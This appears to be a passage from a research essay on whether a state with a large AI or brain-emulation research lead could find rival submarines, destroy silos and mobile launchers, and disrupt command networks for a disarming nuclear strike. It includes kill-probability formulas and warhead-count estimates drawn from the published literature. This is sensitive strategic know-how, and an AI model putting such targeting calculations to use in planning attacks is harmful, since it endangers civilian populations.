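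Lowering the detection threshold would reveal submarines with fainter signals but also produce more false alarms. A wide search may involve a million decisions an hour about whether a signal is present. If one in 10,000 is a false alarm, searchers get 2,400 false contacts a day while looking for perhaps five submarines. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software loses its targets even with unlimited computing power. This limit matters for emulations because they would mainly supply cheap expert thinking.

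The equation does not limit how many sensors a state can build. A state whose research lead made them cheap could place large numbers of them close to wherever the submarines might be, which is more promising than trying to hear one submarine across an ocean.

### How the United States followed Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, American submarines regularly followed Soviet missile submarines, though most outside analysts thought this was impossible. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) compiles the public evidence, which is the best historical support for the idea that a technological lead can expose a rival's fleet.

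Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so to threaten the United States, boats from the northern bases had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had laid a network of seabed hydrophones called SOSUS, which used a layer of the deep ocean that traps sound. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises, so it bends back towards the slow layer from above and below. SOSUS could therefore detect a noisy submarine from hundreds of miles away.

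SOSUS gave only a rough position, so aircraft and quiet attack submarines searched the area. An attack submarine might follow its target for an entire patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again. American submarines collided with Soviet boats they were following at least three times in 1970 alone. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2001) describes an American submarine that followed a Soviet one for fifty days in 1978 without the Soviet crew noticing.

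According to *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), trailing Soviet submarines worked only while the boats were noisy, their crews did not know how often the Americans followed them, and they patrolled in the open sea. These conditions ended as Soviet spies in the US Navy revealed the tracking, later boats became quieter, and, from the 1970s, new Delta-class submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect them there, in areas that Western analysts called *bastions*. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) reports that by 1982 American intelligence judged protecting these boats to be the Soviet navy's first wartime task.

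The bastions were too shallow for the deep sound layer to help detect submarines there, but the US Navy kept hunting with ships towing long hydrophone arrays, temporary seabed networks and attack submarines that waited for Soviet boats to leave port. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which would have revealed patrol tactics and timing. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

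No war tested that confidence, and much of the evidence is still secret. In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) praises Long and Green's research but warns that critics will object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". Even so, the record supports Press's warning that a fleet can become exposed without its owner noticing.

The West could track Soviet missile submarines, but its own were essentially immune to Soviet attack in the same period. Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, concludes that, generally, how hard it is for submarines to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

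A state with a research lead might find the intelligence side of this effort easier to repeat than the acoustic side. If its emulations or other AI could break a rival's codes or enter its networks, they might learn where the rival's submarines patrol without having to detect them by sound. The rival could respond by keeping patrol plans off its networks and letting captains choose their own routes.

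### Better analysis of passive sonar

Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, sensing from space and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*). Sanchez concluded that only AI processing of passive sonar signals can improve submarine detection, and that the improvement is gradual.

Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion from the technical literature. Neural networks can help classify sounds when they have enough training data, and the most successful systems combine them with ocean physics and conventional signal processing. But performance still falls when the signal is weak relative to the noise, as it normally is with a quiet submarine. An attacker would also have few recordings of a rival's newest boats. A defender with fixed sensors can record its own waters all year, so Stefanick expects AI to help the defender more.

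A state with emulations could assign a copy of its best sonar analyst to every hydrophone, day and night. That would probably reduce classification errors and catch brief contacts that a tired crew would miss, but it would not raise the signal above the noise.

The targeted country can deploy decoys. An underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine may be enough, because shallow water filters out the high frequencies that would distinguish the real submarine at a distance. Rubin, a Russian design bureau, advertises an undersea drone, Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has a range of more than 1,400 kilometres.

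### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Existing sensors can detect this distortion from about 1 kilometre away, and some claim a range of 6 kilometres for quantum magnetometers. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so it is 216 times weaker at 6 kilometres than at 1.

A reliable 6-kilometre sensor would still be a serious threat. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour would search a strip 12 kilometres wide, or 4,800 square kilometres an hour. A hundred such aircraft could sweep 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Russia's or China's likely patrol areas, in a little over six hours. This estimate favours the attacker because it ignores false alarms and the part of the sensor's range used up by the aircraft's height and the submarine's depth.

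Aircraft on such a search would also have to survive the rival's fighters and air defences. Stefanick adds that very sensitive detectors would be easy to fool with decoys that produce a similar magnetic signal. For these reasons he thinks quantum sensors would be most useful to a defender looking for intruders.

Other physical traces look less promising. Sensors can distinguish a submarine's electric field from natural noise only within tens of metres. Gravity surveys from ships and aircraft pick out features 1 to 10 kilometres across, whereas a missile submarine is about 170 metres long.

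### Radar and lasers in space

Satellite radar can measure the surface of the sea but cannot directly detect what is beneath it. A moving submarine leaves turbulence and internal waves that sometimes spread upwards and change the pattern of ripples on the surface. The United States and the Soviet Union worked on detecting these traces, and researchers have studied radar images of them since the 1970s.

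Chinese simulations cited by Stefanick show that radar can detect such a wake in the right conditions. Detection becomes much less likely if the submarine is slow or deep, if the wind is strong, or if the radar is far away and moving slowly relative to its distance. Missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite radar could detect them with high probability and few false alarms. Defenders can also jam the radar or feed it false targets.

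The Qingdao marine science laboratory in China was reported in 2020 to be developing a satellite laser sensor, or *lidar*, that could pinpoint submarines at depths of up to 500 metres. A one-joule pulse of green light contains about 3 billion billion photons. If the water halves the light every 15 metres, fewer than one photon on average would survive the 1,000-metre round trip. More would survive in the very clearest water, but they would scatter so widely that a satellite's telescope would rarely catch one.

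Lidar is more plausible against submarines near the surface, so the simplest way for a submarine to avoid it is to stay deep. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need to fire about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second for three to hit a submarine 10 metres wide. That takes about 2 kilowatts of laser power and covers only a single line of sea. Cloud also blocks the laser, and clouds cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time.

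The Guardian reports that most announcements about submarine detection come from China and describes many of them as speculative. A government might exaggerate its abilities to worry rivals, or keep quiet about real ones, so public claims, or the lack of them, are weak evidence of what it can do.

### Fleets of undersea drones

Drones could compensate for the short range of sensors by carrying them close to the submarine. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of drones, aided by AI, might one day leave American missile submarines vulnerable. Stefanick disagrees, citing the drones' limited energy and communication.

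Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an advanced fuel cell could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots, which takes about 12 days. Following one boat through a 150-day British patrol would take a relay of at least a dozen drones, not counting the extra drones needed to cover journeys to and from the patrol area. Small nuclear reactors would give drones more endurance, but the drones would then need the same elaborate quieting as a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much.

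Because radio does not work at depth, a drone would have to signal its replacement by sound. Stefanick assumes the signal carries 10 kilometres, a range he considers generous, and he thinks a signal that loud would probably not stay secret. Since nobody knows where the submarine will be when a drone runs low on energy, replacements have to wait everywhere. Spacing them 10 kilometres apart over 10 million square kilometres of ocean takes 100,000 drones. If the signal carried only 5 kilometres, 400,000 would be needed.

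Emulations might solve one of the problems that Stefanick expects to slow such drones down. A drone far from home must cope with currents, fishing nets, decoys and a submarine trying to escape, as an attack submarine's crew does today. An emulated submariner aboard could make the necessary judgments, provided the computer used little enough power. Cheaper manufacturing could also make a fleet of 100,000 drones less far-fetched. But a fleet that size would be hard to hide, and the rival could jam its signals, capture some of the drones to study, or lead them away with decoys.

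Drones and seabed sensors are more practical near a state's own coast, where it can recharge them and connect them by cable. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a Chinese network in five layers, from the seabed to space, that could make it harder for American and allied submarines to hide in the western Pacific. Such a network might make submarines fairly easy to find in one region without changing much in the rest of the ocean.

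### Searching a rival's home waters

Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where the area to search is smaller but searching is more dangerous. Stefanick analysed a hypothetical American search of either country's patrol areas. He assumed that five submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, that the United States knows which fifth of the area each one is in, and that it sends ten attack submarines, two for each target. He also assumed that each attack submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres with no false alarms, and that nobody interferes with the search.

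Two hunters then search 400 square kilometres an hour between them, and covering one submarine's 600,000 square kilometres takes about 63 days. That would be enough to find a stationary target, but a moving one can move into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of detecting it by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the 63 days. Reaching a 95 per cent chance of detecting one boat takes about 180 days. The chance of having detected all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and only 77 per cent after 180.

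These figures cover only detection. To attack all five at once, the hunters would have to keep following the boats they had found while looking for the others. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, and in a crisis it would want many of them elsewhere.

The defenders would be searching too. If they detect intruders at an average rate *a*, and the intruders detect missile submarines at an average rate *b*, the chance that the defenders detect an intruder first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is four times *b*, that chance is 80 per cent. The defenders can raise *a* by adding seabed sensors, and a missile submarine can lead a suspected follower past those sensors. They can also use loud active sonar, since they don't need to hide.

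Stefanick therefore thinks an attacker's best plan is to follow each boat from port in peacetime. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, gave Congress similar advice about China in 2018, saying that its submarines were not loud enough to be found with high certainty once a crisis had begun. Following every boat continuously would take years of preparation, and a rival that discovered the effort might begin to prepare for an attack.

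### Why forecasts of transparent oceans disagree

The best-known forecast that the oceans will become transparent comes from the Australian National University, where Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) judged in *Transparent Oceans?* that this was likely by the 2050s. They held a workshop in 2019 and chose ten issues that would affect the outcome, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and ways for submarines to avoid detection.

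The team gave each issue two possible outcomes and started with even odds. Its members judged how strongly success in one area would promote success in another, mostly choosing between 75 and 90 per cent. They then added evidence from 16 publications, rated the reliability of each, and combined everything using software called Intelfuze. The software uses *subjective logic*, a form of probability that also tracks how uncertain each probability is.

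| Case | Chance that the oceans become transparent | Certainty of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All issues included | 80% | 79% |
| No geographical advantage | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in avoiding detection | 88% | 77% |
| Neither | 83% | 65% |

The team concluded that avoiding detection might become an "insuperable" task, because progress in avoiding detection lowers the chance of transparency only from 88 to 80 per cent. But this small difference largely reflects the team's inputs. The team gave a weight of 90 per cent to each of two issues that directly promote transparency, and 75 per cent to avoiding detection, the only issue that works against it.

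Some of the evidence also has little to do with submarines. A 2018 paper by Germain Boussarie on identifying sharks from DNA in seawater led the team to rate it 90 per cent likely that new sensors would detect the next generation of quiet submarines. A 2015 report by the defence analyst Bryan Clark supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues. Elizabeth Williams, a member of the team, acknowledged in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) that the model is "inherently subjective", but considered it a strength that others can inspect and change the model.

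Stefanick and Sanchez reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond, and Sanchez thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The Australian forecast reaches further ahead, which explains part of the disagreement. But Stefanick's 20 years run to about 2045, so a few extra years cannot explain most of it.

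These studies differ more in their methods than in their dates. Stefanick and Sanchez assess particular technologies, and Stefanick follows the hunt from detection to tracking while the victim fights back. Bradbury and colleagues considered broad areas of science instead of particular sensors, because nobody can predict inventions 30 years ahead. They called an ocean transparent if sensors *may* detect a large object such as a submarine in it. An ocean could meet that definition even if an attacker could not track every submarine at once. *Fluid Foundations* (Mendenhall, 2018) treats transparency as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no forecast.

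The Australian team has a point about surprises, since a study of known sensors cannot rule out an unknown one. A large research lead might also bring the science of the 2050s forward by decades. That would help an attacker if the main obstacle were a shortage of ideas, but much less if it were ocean noise or the time needed to deploy sensors.

A research lead would also undermine one of Stefanick's two main reasons for confidence. He expects sensors and data processing to improve at a similar pace in the United States, Russia and China, so each can use new technology to protect its own submarines. A state with a large lead could have better drones, quieter attack submarines and better ways to recognise decoys before its rivals could respond. His other reason, the difficulty of following several quiet boats through a noisy sea full of false contacts, would still apply.

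The danger would therefore be greatest for a country whose submarines are few, noisier than its rivals', and forced to leave port through waters its enemies can watch. China fits that description best today. It is also expanding and improving its undersea forces. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that this was arguably the most consequential growth of undersea military power since the Cold War.

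## Destroying silos and mobile launchers before they fire

An attacker that could sink every submarine would still have to destroy the missiles on land before they are launched. Those missiles carry about four fifths of China's warheads and half of Russia's deployed ones. Only a very close explosion can destroy a missile in a silo. A nuclear weapon can destroy a mobile launcher from nearly 3 kilometres away, but the attacker has to know where the launcher will be when the weapon arrives.

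### How accuracy decides an attack on silos

The chance that one warhead destroys a silo depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius is how close the warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The circular error probable is the weapon's median miss distance, so half the shots land within it. The standard formula is:

*kill probability = 1 − 0.5ˣ, where x = (lethal radius ÷ circular error probable)²*

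A warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo if its median miss distance equals the greatest distance at which it can destroy the silo. Halving the miss distance raises the chance to 94 per cent, and cutting it to a third raises the chance to 99.8 per cent.

Press applies this kind of calculation to an attack by the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, on a Russian silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Each warhead has a yield of 335 kilotons. In 1985 the missile's circular error probable was 183 metres, and two warheads had a 79 per cent chance of destroying the silo. The circular error probable is now about 120 metres, and Press puts the chance at 96 per cent.

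Press does not give the reliability of the warheads, some of which will fail to arrive or explode. If every warhead worked, the 1985 figure would imply a lethal radius of 194 metres, and the chance today would be 97 per cent. A reliability of about 91 per cent, with a lethal radius of 209 metres, matches both of Press's figures. A reliability of 80 per cent would give only 93 per cent today.

With the 91 per cent figure, an attack on 300 silos would turn out as follows. The last row uses Press's estimate for missiles with new fuzes, which adjust the height of the explosion and so have much the same effect as better accuracy.

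| Circular error probable | One warhead destroys a silo | Two warheads destroy a silo | Silos left after two each | Silos left after three each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 m | 54% | 79% | 63 | 29 |
| 120 m | 80% | 96% | 12 | 2 |
| 60 m | 91% | 99% | 2 | 0.2 |

Even with a 96 per cent chance of destroying each silo, an attacker would leave 12 missiles on average after using 600 warheads, a third of all those the United States has deployed. If each silo's survival is independent of the others', the chance of destroying all of them is about 1 in 200,000.

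Sending a third warhead makes destroying a silo much more likely, but for decades planners thought they could send no more than two. The first explosion can destroy or deflect a warhead arriving soon afterwards, which strategists call fratricide. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains why Lieber and Press think accuracy has removed this problem. An inaccurate warhead may explode without destroying the silo and then destroy or deflect the next warhead. A very accurate warhead leaves the silo standing only if it fails to explode, in which case it does not interfere with the next one.

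None of this requires a large research lead. Lieber and Press point out in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons* that accuracy has improved through widely available technology, within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan. Submarine missiles have improved even more than land-based ones. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their work, they estimate that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now.

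Further research on accuracy would also add little. With an accuracy of 60 metres, a warhead that works misses the silo about once in 4,500 shots, so nearly all the silos that survive do so because warheads failed. Emulations could speed up the analysis that finds the causes of failure, but engineers need test flights to show that they have fixed them. To be 95 per cent confident that a missile works at least 99 per cent of the time, a state would need about 300 successful tests in a row, and a rival would notice them.

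### Smaller warheads and less fallout

A nuclear weapon's lethal radius grows with the cube root of its yield, so an attacker that halves the miss distance can use a warhead one eighth as powerful and have the same chance of destroying a silo. Press writes that the miss distance of American ballistic missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985. A warhead of about 5 kilotons, one sixty-fourth of the yield, should therefore be as effective against a silo as a 335-kiloton warhead was then.

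Accuracy also lets the attacker explode the warhead higher above the ground. During the Cold War, destroying a hard target required an explosion at ground level, which creates a great deal of radioactive fallout. A very accurate warhead can destroy some of the same targets from a height where, according to Press, the explosion would produce little or no fallout.

Pimpale suggests that very small warheads could cut civilian deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. The strike would be no more likely to succeed, but a government might be more willing to consider it. That government would still have to worry about retaliation from surviving weapons, which could carry larger warheads and hit populated areas.

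Press expects that attackers will soon be able to use mostly conventional weapons. But *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points out that a cruise missile launched from an aircraft or submarine takes hours to reach nuclear targets deep inside Russia or China. Unless the attacker had faster missiles or could hide their approach, the victim could detect the attack and have plenty of time to fire.

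### How far a launcher can drive

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Even after it found a launcher, the launcher could drive away while the coalition's weapon was in flight.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated how many warheads an attacker would need for each launcher. Suppose the attacker knows exactly where a moving launcher is when a missile leaves a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. The flight takes 14 minutes. By then the launcher may be anywhere within a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the flight time, and the attacker has to hit all the roads inside it:

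*warheads needed = road density × π × (speed × time)² ÷ (2 × lethal radius)*

Li used China's average road density at the time, 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre, and a lethal radius of 2.875 kilometres for a 100-kiloton warhead. Where roads are very dense, the attacker must cover the whole circle.

| Speed of launcher | Warheads needed, average roads | Warheads needed, very dense roads |
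|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Li doubted that such a heavy vehicle could keep up 90 kilometres an hour. He assumed that China would have about 20 of these launchers and concluded that the United States could spare enough warheads to destroy them all if it could locate them. China now has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. If they drove at 40 kilometres an hour on average roads, destroying them all would take about 1,050 warheads, well over half of those the United States has deployed.

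Any delay between the last sighting and the launch of the weapon sharply raises the number of warheads needed, because that number grows with the square of the time between sighting and impact. If the sighting is 7 minutes old when the missile leaves, the attacker needs about 18 warheads per launcher instead of 8. If it is 16 minutes old, the attacker needs 37, or nearly 4,900 for all 132 launchers, which is more than the entire American stockpile of 3,700. The circle somewhat overstates the problem, since roads bend and a launcher cannot drive straight outwards in every direction. On the other hand, Fetter and Sankaran give 20 to 40 minutes as the usual flight time of long-range missiles, much longer than Li's 14. They estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for one that could use several roads or leave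 them.

An attacker could use fewer warheads by steering them during flight. If a satellite tracked the launcher and sent its position to a warhead that could manoeuvre, one or two warheads might be enough. The United States has chosen not to build nuclear missiles that receive information after launch, because an enemy might block the signal or divert the weapon. One expert told Press that if an enemy's weapons accepted such updates, "we'd be in there in a minute". American ballistic missile warheads also cannot change course after they separate from the missile, about 10 minutes after launch.

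A research lead could change attacks on mobile launchers most through steerable weapons. These need better guidance and more secure communications, which are familiar engineering problems that a state with thousands of emulated engineers might solve quickly. The state would then need to build and test the new missiles in large numbers, and an attack would depend on tracking the launchers without interruption from the time the missiles were fired until they landed.

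### Watching roads from space

Satellite cameras cannot track targets continuously because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran say these coincide about 30 per cent of the time over land. In 2021, two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at once for only 64 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud. One mode produces a detailed image of the ground, including parked vehicles, and another detects moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of the waves they reflect. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 radar satellites meant to find mobile launchers. The fleet could have imaged a given area between 20 and 40 per cent of the time, with an average wait of 7 minutes. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

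Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each. But each one covers ground about a hundred times more slowly than those in the 2007 study, so a dollar of construction buys at most about twice as much coverage. Launch costs have fallen more, from about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

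The most thorough estimate of what it would take to track launchers this way is in *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald simulated several fleets of radar satellites, modelled how the searcher's uncertainty about each launcher's location grows, and calculated the attack needed to cover the area where the launcher could be. A working system would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The United States could afford that, but MacDonald found that the system would be vulnerable to cheap or existing countermeasures, and so unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

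Li's paper shows how simple such countermeasures can be. A row of three-storey buildings close to the road blocks the view of a satellite low in the sky, so it can see the launcher less than a quarter of the time. Roadside trees can hide the launcher almost completely. Radar that detects moving vehicles also loses a launcher that drives across the satellite's line of sight, because the vehicle is getting neither closer nor further away. The gap lasts only 36 to 100 seconds, but if the launcher is turning at a busy junction, the radar may be unable to pick it out from the other vehicles afterwards.

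The defender can also make a launcher reflect less radar. Li calculated that enclosing it in a box with flat, slightly tilted sides could deflect most of the waves away from the satellite. Cutting the reflection to a fiftieth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200, and cutting it to a thousandth would raise it to more than 2,000. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that crews can also hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels. Driving faster makes the launcher easier for moving-target radar to see but greatly enlarges the area the attacker must hit, so a crew might drive slowly while it hopes to stay hidden and speed up once it expects an attack.

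Some of these tricks would fail against a fleet of thousands of satellites. One of them would usually have a good angle, and neither buildings nor a change of direction would hide a launcher for long. A fleet that size is now plausible, since SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 communication satellites in orbit by April 2024, although radar satellites need more power. Pimpale argues that AI could reduce the unit cost of such systems by orders of magnitude. A large fleet would also survive attacks better, since shooting down a few satellites would leave few gaps and the owner could launch replacements. The victim could still jam the radars or hide launchers in tunnels, where satellites can't see them.

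### Telling a launcher from a truck

The satellites would produce far too many pictures for people to examine. Image-recognition software can search them quickly, but launchers are so rare that even with a very low error rate, false targets can far outnumber real ones. Fetter and Sankaran report that if software mistook 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. If the attacker fired eight warheads at every suspected launcher, it would use about 800 for each real one it destroyed.

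Software's estimates of its own accuracy can also be badly wrong. The US Air Force trained a program to recognise a missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen almost from above. The program was right 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. The test was public by 2021, and recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so the figures are weak evidence of what is possible now. But the attacker still has to train on pictures taken in peacetime, when a careful rival does not show all its camouflage and decoys.

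Emulations could be good at checking suspected launchers. If software flagged 100 false targets for each of 132 real launchers, there would be about 13,000 suspects to check. Ten thousand copies of an experienced photo interpreter could examine them all in a few minutes, using knowledge of how missile units behave as well as how launchers look. Human-level judgement would therefore help most with mistakes that any expert would spot.

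Better analysis of satellite photographs would not help if the launcher looks the same as other vehicles in them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary heavy truck. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that the best satellite photographs could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet roads. An attacker might still notice where the truck came from, who escorted it or what radio signals it sent, so the defender would have to disguise those as well. Fetter and Sankaran suggest hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

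A war leaves little time to correct mistakes, and a state attempting a disarming strike would have to get everything right the first time. In 1991, the operators of the American Patriot defence system were able to make corrections between attacks. Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell and the debris confused the system, which needed 11 software changes before it worked properly against them.

### Lieber and Press and their critics

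In their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press made the broadest case that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable. They argued that more accurate weapons had undermined hardened shelters and that better sensors were undermining concealment. Press has since noted that drones can now circle outside a rival's airspace for long periods, and that sensors hidden on the ground can identify vehicles by vibration, sound or radiation. Continuous observation also shows how missile units usually behave, which makes their movements easier to predict. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise concludes that the United States and others are increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

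In 2018 Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to a shorter version of the article in a published letter. They accepted that silos had become more vulnerable but thought this mattered little, since only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos and both had known of the danger for decades. They argued that the article's case therefore depended on sensors, and that it listed improvements that would help the searcher without also studying what the hiding side could do. They expected electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons to improve too.

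Lieber and Press replied that accurate weapons also threaten the shelters, bunkers and command posts that mobile missiles and aircraft rely on. They agreed that countermeasures can work but thought rich countries would find it easier to keep up than poor ones. A launcher crew that once had little to fear deep inside its own country now has to time its movements to avoid radar satellites and watch for sensors on the ground.

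China has since weakened Carr and MacDonald's first point by building three large silo fields. Their second point has held up better, and MacDonald's thesis later supplied much of the comparison they had found missing. Lieber and Press did study one case in detail, North Korea's road network, but Ludvik notes that they admit the results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. The disagreement depends partly on which state is searching and which is hiding. Lieber and Press's reply fits a rich state searching a small, poor one, while MacDonald's result suggests that a large and competent defender can hide its launchers for far less than the search would cost.

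If the attacker had a large research lead, a big country would resemble a small one in this respect. The defender could still use nets, tunnels and disguises, which need no advanced research, but it would know less about the sensors it was trying to evade.

The best-known technical rebuttal concerns submarines, not silos or mobile launchers. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of American missile submarines. They said that any serious assessment had to begin with the greatest distance at which a hunter could hear one. Lieber and Press had already answered a similar complaint from Saperstein by noting that the United States had trailed Soviet submarines, which were much noisier, and that new American submarines must evade the sensors of the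 next 30 to 40 years. Whoever is right, quiet American submarines would not help a country that relied on silos or mobile launchers.

### The minutes before launch

Every calculation so far assumes that the victim's missiles are still on the ground when the attack lands. A one in ten chance that the victim launches everything on warning raises the average number of missiles that escape the attack on 300 silos from 12 to about 41.

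American procedures leave little time to launch silo missiles before an attack arrives. Infrared satellites detect the attacking missiles' hot exhaust soon after launch, and radars later confirm that warheads are on the way. The president can order the silo missiles to launch only if both have detected the attack, and must do so at least 9 minutes before the first warhead arrives. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an attack from a Russian missile base on the silos around Minot, North Dakota, would leave the president about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmation.

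A hypersonic glide vehicle, which a missile launches and which then glides through the upper atmosphere, would reduce those 14 minutes to about 2. It would arrive only 3 minutes sooner, but radar would detect it 9 minutes later because it flies so low. The United States could recover most of the lost time by accepting two kinds of satellite evidence instead of waiting for radar. Gliders therefore endanger the missiles mainly if the government requires radar confirmation, a rule it could change much faster than it could rebuild its forces.

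Submarines close to the coast are a greater danger. If a missile took 14 minutes to arrive, a country that followed American procedures would have 5 minutes to detect the attack, confirm it and decide what to do. Pimpale argues that submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, could hit inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 to assess the situation and order a counterattack. The attacker would have to hit all the silos about that quickly. If it used slower missiles for some, it would have to either launch them first, which would give the victim early warning, or let them arrive after the victim knew it was under attack.

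Nobody outside a government can be sure what its leaders would do in those minutes. Leaders might hesitate to launch on warning, because there have been several false alarms and responding to one could start a nuclear war. Vladimir Putin said in 2022 that Russia would respond to a warning by launching hundreds of missiles. An attacker could not use sensors or emulated analysts to confirm in advance that this was a bluff.

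The victim's state of readiness matters as much as the speed of the attack. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most technically feasible, because so much of the victim's arsenal is then in known locations.

| Force | Ordinary peacetime | After an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | Mostly ready to fire | Ready to fire, with leaders expecting an attack |
| Mobile launchers | Mostly in garrisons | Spread out on roads and in shelters |
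| Missile submarines | Some in port | More at sea |
| Bombers | Parked at known bases | Dispersed or ready to take off |
| China's land-based warheads | Mostly stored away from launchers | With the launchers |

Mobile launchers would take far fewer warheads to destroy in their garrisons than after they had dispersed. Suppose China's 132 launchers were parked in groups of six, an arbitrary figure. An attacker could aim two warheads at each of the 22 garrisons, or 44 in all. Once the launchers had dispersed, destroying them would take more than a thousand warheads, even if the attacker knew where every one of them was. An attacker that struck by surprise would therefore hardly need the satellites and recognition software.

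An attacker would need to hide its own preparations. Moving submarines towards a rival's coast or putting weapons in orbit could cause the alert it wanted to avoid. Governments are also most likely to want a disarming strike in a crisis, when the rival has probably begun to disperse its forces. Li recommended that China occasionally move a few launchers to new hiding places in cloudy weather, even in peacetime, and keep their warheads elsewhere until needed. A launcher hidden without its warhead cannot launch on warning, but it could survive to retaliate days later. Li cited a Chinese exercise in which the crew fitted the warhead on the fifth day of a patrol and simulated the launch on the eighth.

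Better surveillance could make a crisis more dangerous even if it could not follow launchers once they had dispersed. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker able to see launchers getting ready to leave might feel it had to strike before they left. The rival, knowing this, would want to disperse earlier.

### Disrupting command networks

Launch on warning depends on a chain of sensors, commanders, communication links and missile crews. If an attacker could interrupt this chain for ten minutes, it might destroy most of the silos before a launch order reached them. Because a temporary disruption could be enough, this is one of the more plausible uses of a research lead in software. An attack on a network also needs no factories and leaves little for satellites to photograph, unlike a new missile.

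Accelerated research might also threaten silos, launchers and submarines at the same time, and so remove the protection a country gets from keeping different kinds of forces.

States build their command networks to survive such attacks. They use several independent ways of sending orders, so an attacker has to block all of them at the right moment. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites to strengthen warning and communication further, because these groups would keep working if a few satellites failed. The attacked state may also have arranged to retaliate without orders from the capital.

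In the best-known recent case, Russia launched a cyberattack as it invaded Ukraine in 2022, disabling modems that used the Viasat satellite network. It hoped to disrupt Ukrainian command, but Ukraine's defence held. More than 100 later cyberattacks on satellite systems in the war were cruder. Fetter and Sankaran infer from this that such methods may work only once, against a victim who does not expect them. Ukraine's networks were also much less protected than a nuclear command system is likely to be.

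An attacker cannot rehearse against the real network, because a realistic test might reveal the method or look like the start of a war. It could build a copy to practise on, and emulations could make far more attempts than a human team. But the copy would include only what the attacker had discovered, so it might omit a backup that would save the victim. The victim might also change its equipment or procedures after the last successful intrusion, even if it had not detected the intrusion.

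Fetter and Sankaran therefore think cyberattacks are unlikely to tempt a state into a nuclear first strike that it would not otherwise launch. A government that had already decided to attack might use them anyway, since a few minutes of confusion could save some of its cities. In a crisis, though, the victim might discover an intrusion meant only to gather intelligence and mistake it for the start of an attack. If its leaders believed they were about to lose contact with their forces, they would have a reason to order them to fire while they still could.

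## Intercepting the weapons that survive

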